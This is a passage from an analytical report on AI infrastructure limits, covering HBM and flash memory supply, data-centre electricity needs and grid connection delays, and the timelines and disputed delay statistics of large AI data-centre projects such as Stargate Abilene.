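The two sides should expect different early signs. In a lasting shortage, HBM prices would rise sharply in the 2027 contracts, and customers would pay in advance for output from fabs that have not opened. Before a glut, buyers would start reselling excess stock, and prices for immediate delivery would fall below contract prices. Cloud companies would then try to renegotiate their contracts, even while memory makers were reporting record profits.

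So far, most signs point to a continuing shortage. Counterpoint expects HBM prices to rise sharply in 2027, and TrendForce expects DRAM price increases to speed up again in the first quarter. Other signs suggest that prices may stop rising, but not that they will fall. The price of one benchmark flash chip stayed flat in October after rising for 21 months, and the chairman of the memory-module company Transcend expects prices to level off.

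The shortage is likely to last through 2027, because the fabs that could end it won't be producing much before then. The forecast for 2030 is much less certain, because it depends on AI spending growing for years after the new fabs open, and the makers can't know whether it will. A forecaster can treat memory supply as nearly fixed until the end of 2027 but should use a wide range after that. A glut caused by makers building too much would let AI companies deploy faster, but if the cause were a fall in AI spending, cheap memory wouldn't speed up deployment much.

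### New fabs and Chinese producers

| Source of new supply | Expected date |
|---|---|
| Micron, two fabs in Idaho | 2027 at the earliest |
| SK Hynix, new facilities in South Korea and the United States | Little relief before late 2027 |
| Most of the industry's major new fabs | 2028 |

The first two dates come from CSIS. The third comes from Counterpoint, as reported in 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026). As with processors, a new fab starts well below full output. HBM takes even longer because the maker has to stack and test it, and the accelerator company has to approve it.

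Chinese producers are expanding sooner. CXMT, the largest Chinese DRAM maker, took 9% of world DRAM revenue in the third quarter, up from 5% a year earlier. Because the whole market also grew, CXMT's revenue rose more than eightfold. Its shipments grew by about half if its prices rose as steeply as those of DDR5, or slightly more than doubled if its prices followed the average. It also earned more from servers than from phones for the first time, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26*.

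Western companies can't easily use this supply. The Pentagon lists CXMT and the flash maker YMTC among companies it links to China's military, and American export controls apply to both. Apple has argued for limited use of Chinese memory, and one proposal would confine it to devices sold in China. That could still leave more memory from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron for buyers elsewhere, but it would do little directly for HBM. Counterpoint expects CXMT to lose market share as its rivals start selling HBM4.

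### Flash stacked like HBM

Another possibility is high-bandwidth flash, a design that SanDisk first proposed and SK Hynix later joined. It stacks flash dies in the same way as HBM. Ma and Patterson compare the two:

| One stack | High-bandwidth flash | HBM4 |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 512 gigabytes | 48 gigabytes |
| Read speed | 1,638 gigabytes a second | 1,638 gigabytes a second |
| Delay before data arrives | Microseconds | 10 to 100 nanoseconds |
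| Smallest read | 4,096 bytes | 32 bytes |
| Power | Up to 80 watts | 40 watts |
| Tolerance for rewriting | Low | High |

Flash wears out with repeated writing, so it can't hold the constantly growing KV cache. It suits data that rarely changes, such as a model's weights or a large document library that many requests use. Ma and Patterson conclude that flash can't replace all HBM.

In the running example, flash would replace very little of the rack's HBM. One flash stack could hold all 500 gigabytes of Kimi K2.6's weights, but reading them would take 0.3 seconds per token, compared with 0.87 milliseconds from the rack's HBM. Matching the rack's speed would take about 350 stacks. The weights fill only 0.5 of the rack's 13.4 terabytes of HBM, so moving them to flash would free less than 4% of it. The saving would be larger for models with many times more weights, or for small systems that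 now need extra accelerators just to hold the model.

Ma and Patterson present high-bandwidth flash as a research direction and leave open how software would handle its slow reads and limited writes. Flash is also currently scarce, so manufacturers would have to divert it from solid-state drives already in demand for data centres, phones and PCs.

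## Checking the supply of power

An AI data centre needs about two and a half times as much electricity as its accelerators use. The service with one million simultaneous users needs about 18 megawatts (MW) in all, a modest load for a large utility. If each user submits a new 128,000-token document, the service needs about 735 MW, nearly the output of a nuclear reactor. In the busiest American market, the wait for grid power has reached seven years. Developers who won't wait that long generate power on site, mostly from gas, so for them power is more a matter of time and money than a fixed limit.

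### From chips to megawatts

A forecaster starts with the power rating of the accelerators and multiplies it by a factor for each layer of equipment around them. Epoch AI estimates these factors for a data centre full of GB200 racks at peak load. Applied to accelerators rated at 1.2 kilowatts (kW) each, they give:

| Equipment counted | Factor | Power per rack |
|---|---|---|
| 72 accelerators | | 86 kW |
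| Plus the rest of the rack, such as general-purpose processors and switches | × 1.53 | 132 kW |
| Plus networking, storage and management outside the rack | × 1.14 | 150 kW |
| Plus cooling, lighting and electrical losses | × 1.4 | 210 kW |

The accelerators therefore take about 40% of the site's power. Nvidia's figures are close to these. Its *Hardware* page lists about 120 kW for the rack, and its *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* lists 1.2 MW for eight racks with their networking and storage, or 150 kW per rack.

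The factor for cooling and losses varies most between sites, because some cooling systems use twice as much power as others. Operators usually publish it as an annual average, which tends to be lower than 1.4 because cooling uses the most power in hot weather. A grid connection, however, has to be large enough for the hottest day.

The next table applies these figures to the running example. It uses 125 kW for the rack alone, a round number between Nvidia's and Epoch AI's figures.

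| Million-user service | Racks | Racks alone | Whole site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000-token inputs | 88 | 11 MW | 18 MW |
| The same, scaled up from the SemiAnalysis test | 350 | 44 MW | 74 MW |
| 128,000-token inputs, 95% reused | 1,260 | 160 MW | 265 MW |
| 128,000-token inputs, all new | 3,500 | 440 MW | 735 MW |

In the first row, each user accounts for about 18 watts, as much as a couple of LED bulbs. An answer takes 29 seconds, so it uses about 0.15 watt-hours, or 0.6 with 350 racks. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), an Epoch AI guide, estimates 0.6 watt-hours for a short question to a free chatbot, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. The two estimates cover different things, but comparing them suggests the conversion is about right.

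Announcements often don't specify whether a data centre's power figure covers the whole site or only the computing equipment. A one-gigawatt (1,000 MW) data centre can power about 340,000 of these accelerators in the first case and 480,000 in the second.

### Energy, capacity and delivery

People who disagree about whether there is enough electricity are often measuring different things. If it ran constantly, the 735 MW service would use 6.4 terawatt-hours a year. American data centres used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity, according to a Berkeley Lab estimate cited in CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*. The service would use about 0.16% of the country's electricity, so power would hardly be a problem if annual energy were all that mattered.

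But the grid has to match supply and demand at every moment, including the hottest afternoon of the year. Planners therefore look at capacity, the most that power plants can deliver at once, and discount each plant for the chance that it won't be available at the peak. PJM, the country's largest grid operator, serves 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C. In the ratings CSIS used, PJM counts 95% of a nuclear plant's rated output, 84% for coal, 78% for gas, 34% for onshore wind and 13% for solar.

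Meeting the service's peak of 735 MW therefore takes about 940 MW of gas plants or 5,650 MW of solar panels. Generating as much energy as the service uses in a year would take only about 2,900 MW of solar panels, if they average a quarter of their rated output. CSIS applied PJM's ratings to the whole country and found that effective capacity had stagnated since 2010, although rated capacity had grown by 172 gigawatts (GW) to 1,318 GW.

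The power also has to reach the site, so a national surplus of electricity does not help a developer whose nearest substation is full. xAI's data centre in Memphis could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid when it opened in 2024 (Works in Progress, *Why American data centers can't plug in*, 2026). When a transmission line is full, cheap plants on the far side may stand idle while expensive local ones run. Such inefficiencies cost the United States an extra $11.5 billion in 2023, according to Works in Progress.

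### How a site gets connected

Procedures differ between utilities, but a large data centre usually goes through these steps:

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| Request | The developer states the location, the load and the date, and usually pays a deposit and shows that it controls the land |
| Study | Engineers simulate the grid at peak demand with the new load added, find which lines and transformers would overload, and estimate the cost of upgrades |
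| Agreement | The developer accepts the cost or withdraws, then signs a contract and posts financial guarantees |
| Upgrades | The utility strengthens lines, builds a substation, and installs transformers and high-voltage circuit breakers |
| Switch-on | The utility tests the equipment and connects the site, often raising the load in stages |

Studies take a long time partly because each one depends on others. If an earlier project withdraws, the upgrades it would have paid for may not be built, and engineers have to study later projects again. Many grid operators now reduce this problem by studying projects in groups. PJM's *Transition Period Interconnection Studies Processing Time and Metrics* (2026) reports on one such group of power plant projects. The three phases of its main study took 120, 183 and 152 days on average, about 15 months in total, and the number of projects fell from 306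 to 130 during the study.

Getting a transformer now often takes longer than the studies. Large transformers are built to order for each site, and few factories make them. NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy*, a university institute's commentary, says lead times were 24 to 30 months before the AI build-out and are now four or five years. If a utility orders the transformer only after 15 months of studies, the site waits five to six years. Utilities can shorten the wait by ordering early or keeping transformers in stock.

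CSIS reports waits of up to seven years in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, which is believable given these figures. Utilities also postpone dates they have already given. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), from SemiAnalysis, describes utilities that promise a load such as 500 MW for 2027 and later move it to 2029 because equipment isn't available. Utilities often pay no penalty for this, even when the developer has committed billions of dollars.

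### What queues and auctions show

The best-known waiting times are for power plants, and forecasters sometimes apply them to data centres by mistake. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's July 2026 figures, reported by the American Public Power Association, show 2,061 GW of power plants and storage waiting to connect in the United States. In 2025 the median wait was well over three years for a connection agreement and more than five years for a plant to start operating. Only 13% of the capacity that developers requested between 2000 and 2020 was running by the end of 2025.

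The plant queue still affects data centres, because a region without enough effective capacity can't safely promise power to a new customer. But the queue has shrunk from a peak of nearly 2,600 GW at the end of 2023, and several grid operators signed connection agreements at record levels in 2025. Gas capacity in the queue rose 86% that year, to 253 GW.

Data centres and other large users wait in separate queues, which are an even poorer guide to future demand because developers ask for power in several places at once to see which utility answers first, and some have no customers yet. *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process* (Walton, 2026) reported in June 2026 that data centres made up almost 90% of the state's 438 GW queue. The state's record peak demand is 91.1 GW.

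Texas has begun to sort these requests. Oncor, the utility that serves Dallas, has 293 GW of data-centre requests in its queue, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The 2,061-Gigawatt Waiting Room* (2026). It put only 45 GW of large loads into the state's new classification process, and 10 GW of that was already running. The approvals are conditional on an audit that Governor Greg Abbott ordered in August and that is due in December. Abbott also paused new data-centre connections until the audit was done. Patel (2026), in *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*, reports a warning from the research firm BNEF that this could cost projects up to $15 billion.

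PJM's capacity auctions give better evidence of a real shortage, because sellers commit to having plants available and face penalties if they fail. In July 2026, PJM (2026) bought 138,318 MW for the year starting in mid-2028. Even with the capacity that some utilities arrange for themselves, the region was 6,831 MW, or about 4%, short of its reliability requirement. The requirement is meant to limit shortages to no more than one in ten years, so missing it raises the risk of blackouts but doesn't make them certain.

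The price reached the legal cap of $325 per megawatt per day, yet the auction brought in only about 525 MW of new resources, according to Utility Dive. A higher price might have attracted more plants, though few developers could build and connect one by 2028. Because of the cap, the auction also doesn't show how much data centres would pay. At $325, capacity for one rack costs about $25,000 a year, a tiny fraction of the rack's price.

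Part of the shortfall may come from PJM's own calculations. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, rebuilt the model that PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy and estimated that errors in it had cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Even if they are right, PJM's rules still determine what a developer can connect. PJM expects data-centre demand to grow by as much as 70 GW by 2038, and has asked the federal energy regulator to approve an additional auction to fill the gap (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*).

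### Generating power on site

A developer that can't get a grid connection in time can generate power at the data centre (behind-the-meter power). xAI installed 422 MW of gas turbines in Memphis and planned to keep them as backup once the grid connection was ready. Ostrovsky reports that xAI brought a 140 MW data centre online in 122 days this way.

The options differ in how efficiently they turn gas into electricity, and this determines both the fuel bill and the carbon dioxide. Natural gas releases about 0.2 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour of heat, so:

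Carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour of electricity ≈ 0.2 kg ÷ efficiency

The table uses typical efficiencies and assumes a gas price of $4 per million British thermal units, or 1.4 cents per kilowatt-hour of heat. The installation times are rough norms for a buyer whose supplier has equipment available, except for the large plant, whose time reflects the backlog that CSIS described in 2025.

| Option | Time to install | Efficiency | Fuel, cents per kWh | CO₂, kg per kWh |
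|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small gas turbines | Months | 35% | 3.9 | 0.57 |
| Gas engines | One to two years | 45% | 3.0 | 0.44 |
| Fuel cells | Months to a year | 55% | 2.5 | 0.36 |
| Large combined-cycle gas plant | Five years or more | 60% | 2.3 | 0.33 |

A combined-cycle plant is the most efficient option because it uses the turbine's hot exhaust to drive a second, steam-powered turbine. Small turbines waste that heat, but developers can rent some that fit on trailers. Engines produce from a few megawatts to about 20 each and start quickly, but need more maintenance. Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning it. They cost more to buy than turbines or engines, and their cells need replacing every few years.

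Turbines and engines also emit nitrogen oxides, while fuel cells emit almost none. Ostrovsky cites an analysis that University of Tennessee researchers did for TIME. It found that levels of nitrogen dioxide, a gas that aggravates respiratory disease, spiked in Memphis neighbourhoods near xAI's turbines, which reportedly lacked pollution controls. On-site gas is one reason data centres get about 65% of their power from non-renewable sources, compared with about 57% for the American grid as a whole.

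A site that runs without the grid needs spare generators. Suppose ten gas engines can carry the load and each is available 95% of the time. All ten are then available only 60% of the time. With 13 engines, at least ten are available 99.7% of the time, which still leaves the site short for about 27 hours a year. The developer therefore has to buy 30% more equipment than the load requires and still gets less reliable power than most grid customers. The calculation assumes that failures are independent, but a failure of the gas pipeline would stop every engine at once.

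Works in Progress notes that grid power is cheaper on average and more reliable than on-site generation, so most sites will probably want a grid connection eventually, even if they start without one. In a forecast, on-site generation will often move a site's opening date earlier while leaving the site in the queue for a grid connection.

### Using less at peak hours

The cheapest way to connect to the grid sooner may be to promise to use less electricity when power is short. Grid operators build for a peak that lasts only a few hours a year. In 2024, 42% of the Texas grid's capacity went unused half the time, according to Works in Progress.

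Ostrovsky estimates that the American grid would have 76 GW of spare capacity for data centres if they partly shut down at peak times, cutting their annual energy use by 0.25%. That is equivalent to 22 hours a year completely shut down, or 44 hours at half power. This is an extremely good trade for a developer facing years in the queue. If the alternative is a one-year wait, the developer gives up 0.25% of each year's computing and gains a full year's computing in return.

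The offer has limits, though, and Ostrovsky remarks that data centres would already be cutting their load at peaks if it were easy. Heatwaves and cold spells can bring several peaks in a row. Summer peaks often come in the afternoon or early evening, when many people are also using AI. The operator has to be sure that the site will cut its load, so it needs automatic controls and penalties. Spare generating capacity doesn't help a site whose local lines are also full outside the peaks.

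Batteries can make the promise easier to keep. A site can charge them at night and run on them through the peak, so its computers keep working while it draws less power from the grid. The 735 MW service would need about 2,900 MWh of storage to run entirely on batteries for four hours. That could cover an afternoon peak but not a winter storm lasting several days. Batteries emit nothing themselves, but they lose some of the energy they store, and their total emissions depend on how the charging power is generated.

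Rules are beginning to change in favour of flexible sites. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM board proposes backstop capacity auction, data center curtailment plans* that PJM's board wants to be able to curtail data centres. Texas already connects new power plants quickly on the condition that they reduce output when lines are full. According to Martucci (2026) in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, developers are also adopting flexible use and technologies they once considered too unwieldy.

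### Whether power is the tightest limit

CSIS argued in 2025 that electricity limited American computing capacity more than anything else. National demand had barely grown for two decades, so utilities could replace coal plants with wind and solar without adding effective capacity. That left almost no spare capacity for data centres, so each new gigawatt of demand needed a new gigawatt of effective capacity in the same region. Manufacturers of large turbines were booked past 2028, so a gas plant ordered in 2025 was unlikely to run before 2030. CSIS also wrote that the largest cloud companies couldn't get enough electricity for the chips they already had.

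Works in Progress agrees that power is the main bottleneck but blames the connection process. Grid operators charge a small fee to study connection requests and must take them roughly in order of arrival, so speculative projects hold up serious ones. Works in Progress estimates that if 30% of the renewable projects waiting in PJM's queue had been connected, PJM's 2025 capacity auction would have cost 63% less. It proposes auctioning places in a fast-track queue, since developers know better than any official how likely their projects are to succeed.

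The two accounts overlap a good deal. A power plant that can't connect adds nothing to effective capacity, so a slow queue looks like a shortage of generation in the auction. But faster connection studies wouldn't produce transformers or turbines, and three-quarters of the capacity requested between 2000 and 2020 was withdrawn, often for reasons other than the queue. Reforming the queue would help most in the 2030s, once developers had time to build the newly approved plants.

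*Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, a December 2025 newsletter listed on Epoch AI's *AI energy use* page, argues that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Ostrovsky's guide argues similarly that electricity is cheap compared with chips, so anyone who can afford the chips can probably pay for power, even at a high price. Buyers can build gas turbines quickly, add solar power and batteries, or accept cuts at peak times.

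Suppose, for illustration, that a rack costs $3.5 million and lasts five years, or $700,000 a year. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the 210 kW it draws would cost about $147,000 a year. Doubling the price of power would raise the total annual cost by only 17%, while leaving the rack idle for a year would waste $700,000. A developer who already has the chips would therefore lose less by paying double for power for four years than by waiting one year for power at 8 cents.

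Willingness to pay isn't enough, however. The memory shortage shows that high prices bring little extra supply when every factory is full. The same could happen with electricity if turbines were the only way to generate power on site, and CSIS would then be right. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether high prices bring in new supply.

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues provide evidence that they do. They report that companies such as Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells, and the engine makers Bergen Engines and Wärtsilä have been very successful, and that the shortage of large turbines was far easier to get round than many had feared. They agree with CSIS about the grid. They estimate that spare capacity turns negative by 2027 and that the grid gains barely 15 GW of effective capacity a year, which factories and other customers also need. They expect new American data-centre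 capacity to rise from 21 GW in 2026 to 84 GW by 2030. On-site generation would then power well over half of new data centres from 2028.

Meeting that projection would take a great deal of equipment. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect annual sales of on-site power equipment for data centres to pass 50 GW by 2029. In the last American gas boom, from 2001 to 2005, developers added more than 220 GW, or about 44 GW a year, mostly in large plants that had taken years to prepare. The EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency, counted only 6.3 GW of new gas capacity planned for the grid in 2026.

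Developers have announced enough power, but much less is under construction. Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming — maybe* (2026) reports that, as of mid-2026, the nonprofit Global Energy Monitor had found 189 GW of gas power planned for data-centre sites, about twice as much as six months earlier. Only 52 GW of all American gas projects, on-site or not, were under construction. Jenny Martos, who wrote the nonprofit's report, said it was nearly impossible to tell which proposals had a real chance of being built.

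In late 2026, Epoch AI's position looks stronger than CSIS's, at least for large companies that can choose where to build. Buyers kept raising their chip orders through October, which they would be unlikely to do if they had nowhere to run the chips. But the evidence for on-site power is stronger at the scale of 2026 than at the scale forecast for 2029. CSIS's view still holds for a site that has to be in Northern Virginia, or for a smaller developer that can't finance its own power plant.

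For each planned site, a forecaster should look for either a signed grid agreement with transformers on order, or on-site generators with delivery dates, a gas supply and a permit. A site with neither shouldn't count as capacity for the next two or three years, even if its developer has land and customers. Construction delays and local votes can still hold up sites that meet one of these conditions.

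### Why training is harder to place than serving

An operator can serve a model wherever there is power. A single rack can hold all of Kimi K2.6, so the racks in the million-user service don't need to work together. The operator could split them into 11 groups of eight, each group needing about 1.7 MW, and put each group in a different city. A question and its answer take up tens of kilobytes of text, and sending them across a continent adds less than a tenth of a second to an answer that takes 29 seconds. If one region runs short of power, the operator can send new requests elsewhere.

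Agents are somewhat harder to move between sites, because each new request should go to the site that already holds the user's cache. Any other site would have to copy several gigabytes of cache or process the whole text again.

A training run uses many thousands of accelerators on one model. Groups of accelerators process different text and compute how the weights should change, then have to combine their results, usually before the next step. For a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, one full set of changes is 2 terabytes. Sending that over a link of one terabit a second takes 16 seconds, during which the accelerators may be idle. Links inside a data centre are far faster, so developers have preferred to train in one place.

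In *Scaling Intelligence*, Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) forecast how much power the largest training runs will need. They start from this relation:

Growth in power = growth in computation ÷ (growth in chip efficiency × growth in training time)

Computation for the largest runs has grown four- to fivefold a year. The energy efficiency of leading chips improves by about 40% a year, and the forecast assumes that runs get 10% to 20% longer each year. Using middle values for growth and run length, power grows by 4.5 ÷ (1.4 × 1.15), or about 2.8-fold a year. The forecast's full range is 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year. The largest runs drew more than 100 MW in 2025, and by 2030 they would draw 4 to 16 GW. The forecast estimates how much power developers would want if these trends continued and doesn't account for whether utilities could supply that much.

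The upper end would exceed the output of the largest American power plant, which can generate about 7 GW. Developers could then spread a training run over several sites. Google DeepMind has already trained models across more than one campus, and Epoch AI described in an October 2025 report how a 10 GW run could use a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Developers can reduce the data sent between sites by compressing the model updates or combining them less often, though this may make training less efficient. Epoch AI expects developers to build sites of several gigawatts before they spread runs this widely.

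The forecast may also be too high because it assumes that the computation in each run keeps growing at the old rate. Anthropic attributes most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms. Even if the forecast is right, it applies only to the largest runs. In 2025, training, experiments and serving each accounted for about a third of AI's power demand, and most experiments are small enough to run at separate sites. A shortage of very large sites could therefore delay the biggest new models without preventing companies from serving existing ones to more users.

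## Dating when a data centre will open

A large AI data centre usually takes 12 to 18 months to build, but finding land and securing permits and power can stretch the project beyond four years. Developers often announce an opening date before they have done any of this. At the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI, the last buildings seem to have opened about four months late, a good result for a project of over a gigawatt. Dates for sites where construction hasn't begun are much less reliable, and many of those sites will never open. A company that needs more web servers can usually avoid the wait by renting machines already running in a finished building.

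### The stages, and which one sets the finish

The times below are rough norms for a large American site.

| Stage | What it involves | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Buying or leasing a site | Months |
| Permits | Zoning and building approval, plus an air permit for on-site generators | Months to two years |
| Power | A grid connection, or generators with a fuel supply | One to seven years |
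| Shell | Foundations, frame, walls and roof | Six to nine months |
| Cooling and electrical fit-out | Chillers, pipes, transformers and switchgear | Four to eight months |
| Racks | Delivering and connecting the computers | One to three months per building |
| Testing | Running everything under load and fixing faults | Weeks to months |

Many of these stages can run in parallel. A developer can order transformers while it waits for permits, and install chillers on one building while another has no roof. The opening date therefore depends on whichever strand finishes last:

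Opening date = latest of (building fitted out, power available, racks delivered) + testing

Suppose a data centre's building takes 14 months, its racks 9, and testing another 2 once everything is in place. Rystad Energy's *Demand surges, supply strains* (2026) puts the wait for a transformer at more than 160 weeks, or about 37 months. If the developer orders the transformer on the day construction starts, the site opens about 39 months later, and hiring more builders would not bring that date forward. If the developer orders it two years before construction starts, the site opens 16 months after construction starts.

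This rule also explains why dates slip so often. If three independent strands each have an 80% chance of finishing on time, the chance that all three do is only 51%, so a developer with a reasonable estimate for each strand will still be late about half the time.

The building shell rarely determines when a data centre is finished. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article, describes a New Jersey site that the developer DataOne is building for the cloud company Nebius. DataOne planned to deliver the first 50 MW in four months by using prefabricated parts. The shell went up remarkably fast, but some suppliers delivered late, and the cooling and electrical work took much longer than the shell. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the 50 MW took 10 to 11 months, which they still consider very fast.

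### Abilene, from land clearing to operation

The Abilene site has eight buildings, each with about 103 MW of computing equipment. With cooling and other overheads, the site needs about 1.2 GW. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates each step from satellite images, permits and company statements, beginning with land clearing on 31 May 2024. In March 2025 the developer, Crusoe (2025), said the first two buildings would have power in the first half of that year and the other six would be complete by mid-2026.

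| Buildings | Planned date | Epoch AI's estimate of full operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First half of 2025 (power on) | 26 September 2025 |
| 2 | First half of 2025 (power on) | 24 December 2025 |
| 3 and 4 | March 2026, from building permits | 23 May 2026 |
| 5 and 6 | Mid-2026 | 10 September 2026 |
| 7 and 8 | Mid-2026 | 1 November 2026 |

The first two buildings may not have been as late as they look. Oracle, which owns the chips, began delivering racks in June 2025, so Building 1 probably had power by then, but filling it with 50,000 accelerators took another three months. According to Epoch AI, some companies call a site operational when it first draws power and others when the computers are running, so a forecaster has to check which of these an announcement refers to. At another Stargate site, in Shackelford County, Texas, the developer's late 2026 date is for handing the first building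 to the tenant, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026).

The delay is clearer for the last six buildings. In March 2025 Crusoe expected them to take about 15 more months, but they took about 19, a quarter longer. The whole site took 29 months, which is within the 1 to 3.6 years that Epoch AI gave in November 2025 for the time from the start of construction to the first gigawatt. But Epoch AI also forecast then that Abilene would reach a gigawatt in July 2026. Six buildings need only about 0.9 GW, so the site probably didn't pass a gigawatt until November.

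Even close observers had trouble working out when the project's middle buildings would be running. On 17 April 2026 Epoch AI reported that four buildings were running. Five days later a post by Oracle implied that only two were, and Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that it moved its dates for Buildings 3 and 4 to late May and for Buildings 7 and 8 from July to November. Buildings 3 and 4 had looked complete from above in March, but few cars were parked beside them. Where's Your Ed At, a newsletter sceptical of the AI boom, reported that spring that a third building was finished but had hardly any equipment inside. The newsletter was right about the delay, though Oracle had handed over six buildings to its customer by September.

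Some of the dates remain uncertain. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that Buildings 3 and 4 were still not online in June, so the late May date may be too early. For the last two buildings, Epoch AI noted that Building 8 looked about the same in March as Building 3 had in September, and assumed it would also need seven months to finish. Building 3 actually took about eight months, so the comparison now suggests mid-November.

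When a site has a roof but no announced date, Epoch AI assumes 150 days from roof to first operation, or longer if the cooling or power equipment isn't there. Building 4 had its roof by late September 2025 and took about eight months to start operating, so 150 days is closer to a minimum for a building of this size.

The million-user service with new 128,000-token inputs would need enough chips to fill five of Abilene's buildings. The service could have opened in September 2026, 27 months after work began. With short inputs, it would need an eighth of the chips in one building.

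### The record for a single site

Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre had grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. The record rose from 80,000 H100-equivalents (the computing power of that many Nvidia H100 chips) to 760,000 at Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio in May 2026. The estimate is based on ten record-holders whose sizes and dates are uncertain. When Epoch AI varied the sizes and dates at random, growth was mostly between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year, or a doubling every five to ten months. An earlier study, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), found a doubling time of nine months for leading systems.

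The record is good evidence of how much computing power a company can put in one place, which matters most for the largest training runs. It is a poor guide to total capacity because Prometheus had less than 4% of the computing power of all AI chips sold by the end of 2025, and all the sites in Epoch AI's dataset together had 26%.

Total capacity can also grow while the record for the largest site stays the same. Epoch AI expected SpaceX's Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026 and no site to be much larger until late 2027. Between May and November 2026, Abilene added about 760,000 H100-equivalents, as much as Prometheus's total capacity in May, but never became the largest site.

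The computing power of newly sold chips doubles about every nine months. That is within the uncertainty of the seven-month estimate for the largest single site, so the difference does not show that AI computing is becoming concentrated in the biggest sites. A forecaster should use chip sales to estimate total growth and the single-site record only to judge how large one project can be.

### The dispute over delayed projects

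Many news reports in 2026 said that up to half of the American data-centre capacity planned for the year was late or cancelled. The claim comes from a worldwide outlook that the research firm Sightline Climate (2026) published in February. Sightline tracked 777 sites of more than 50 MW that developers had announced since 2024. About 140 of these, totalling at least 16 GW, were due to open in 2026. Only about 5 GW of that was under construction, and the other 11 GW had only been announced.

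Construction takes 12 to 18 months, so those figures, taken literally, mean that nearly 70% of the capacity would miss the year. Sightline's estimate was lower, at 30% to 50%, because it drew on what happened in 2025. According to the outlook as reposted by TMIA, 26% of the capacity due in 2025 slipped and another 10% of projects quietly moved their dates. Sightline expected the capacity to be late and did not say that developers had cancelled it.

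The claim changed as it spread. On 1 April Bloomberg used Sightline's American figures, about 12 GW due in 2026 with 5 GW under construction, and according to Knuhtsen and colleagues other outlets soon wrote that half of all data centres were cancelled. In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reported the same 777 sites and 16 GW as the findings of Currence, which is Sightline under a new name, as CTVC's *The IPO boom is back, baby!* explains. In October, POWER Orlando's *Tech companies need more data centers* (2026), a radio station's copy of an article by a rigging contractor, repeated the claim. These reports all rest on one count from February, so they don't independently confirm each other.

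Knuhtsen and colleagues object that Sightline missed most of the construction under way. They counted more than 5 GW being built by the two largest cloud companies alone, based on satellite data. They also say that Sightline's list leans towards big, publicly announced projects by inexperienced developers, which are the most likely to be delayed. Their own forecast for the end of 2026 had changed by about 1% in six months for sites that cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for sites they rent.

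SemiAnalysis sells that forecast, and a forecast can be stable without being accurate. Other counts support part of the objection, though:

| Count | What it covers | Gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Sightline, February 2026 | Worldwide, due in 2026 and under construction | 5 |
| BloombergNEF, March 2026, quoted by Archdesk | All US sites under construction | 15.9 |
| Industrial Info Resources, in Data Center Post | All US sites under construction | 24 |
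| SynMax, a satellite-data firm | Claimed for 2026 at first | Over 30 |
| SynMax | Now likely for 2026 | About 10 |

The two larger construction figures include sites that will open after 2026, so they don't prove that Sightline's count was too low by a factor of three to five. SynMax's figure of 10 GW is close to what Sightline's estimate implies, since 16 GW less 30% to 50% leaves 8 to 11 GW. But SemiAnalysis expected about 21 GW of new American capacity in 2026. Different definitions alone can't convincingly explain a gap that large, and the year's final figures should show which estimate was closer.

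Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that a record of nearly 6 GW of data centre capacity opened worldwide in 2025, and that Sightline expected 2026 to exceed it. Even if half of the capacity planned for 2026 were late, the remaining 8 GW would be about a third more than in 2025.

Both firms also give little weight to many announcements. Currence thinks roughly half of announced American capacity will never be built, and Knuhtsen and colleagues move most early projects to 2028 or later. One of their examples is Data City, a planned 5 GW campus whose first 300 MW was due in 2026. Satellite images show no work there, and the developer's website contains little besides a contact button. It was a mistake to count such a project as planned capacity, and counting it as delayed makes the industry look less reliable than it is.

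A cancelled plan doesn't always mean lost capacity. OpenAI dropped a 900 MW expansion at Abilene in early 2026, and Microsoft took it over. A site that already has power and approvals can also stall because its owner changes its plans. SemiAnalysis had earlier found that Microsoft froze several such campuses.

### Equipment and labour

Long waits for equipment mostly delay developers who order late. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that most critical electrical and cooling products take more than a year to arrive, and that several large manufacturers have sold their main product lines three to four years ahead. A single part can hold up the rest. For example, the bushings for one maker's tap changers, which adjust a transformer's voltage, take three to five years to arrive. New factories won't shorten these waits soon, because they take two or three years to build.

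Buyers now pay deposits to hold their places in the queue, often 10% to 15% for on-site power systems. This favours rich companies. It also helps forecasters, because a developer that has paid a deposit is more likely to be serious. Some American companies have also turned to Chinese suppliers.

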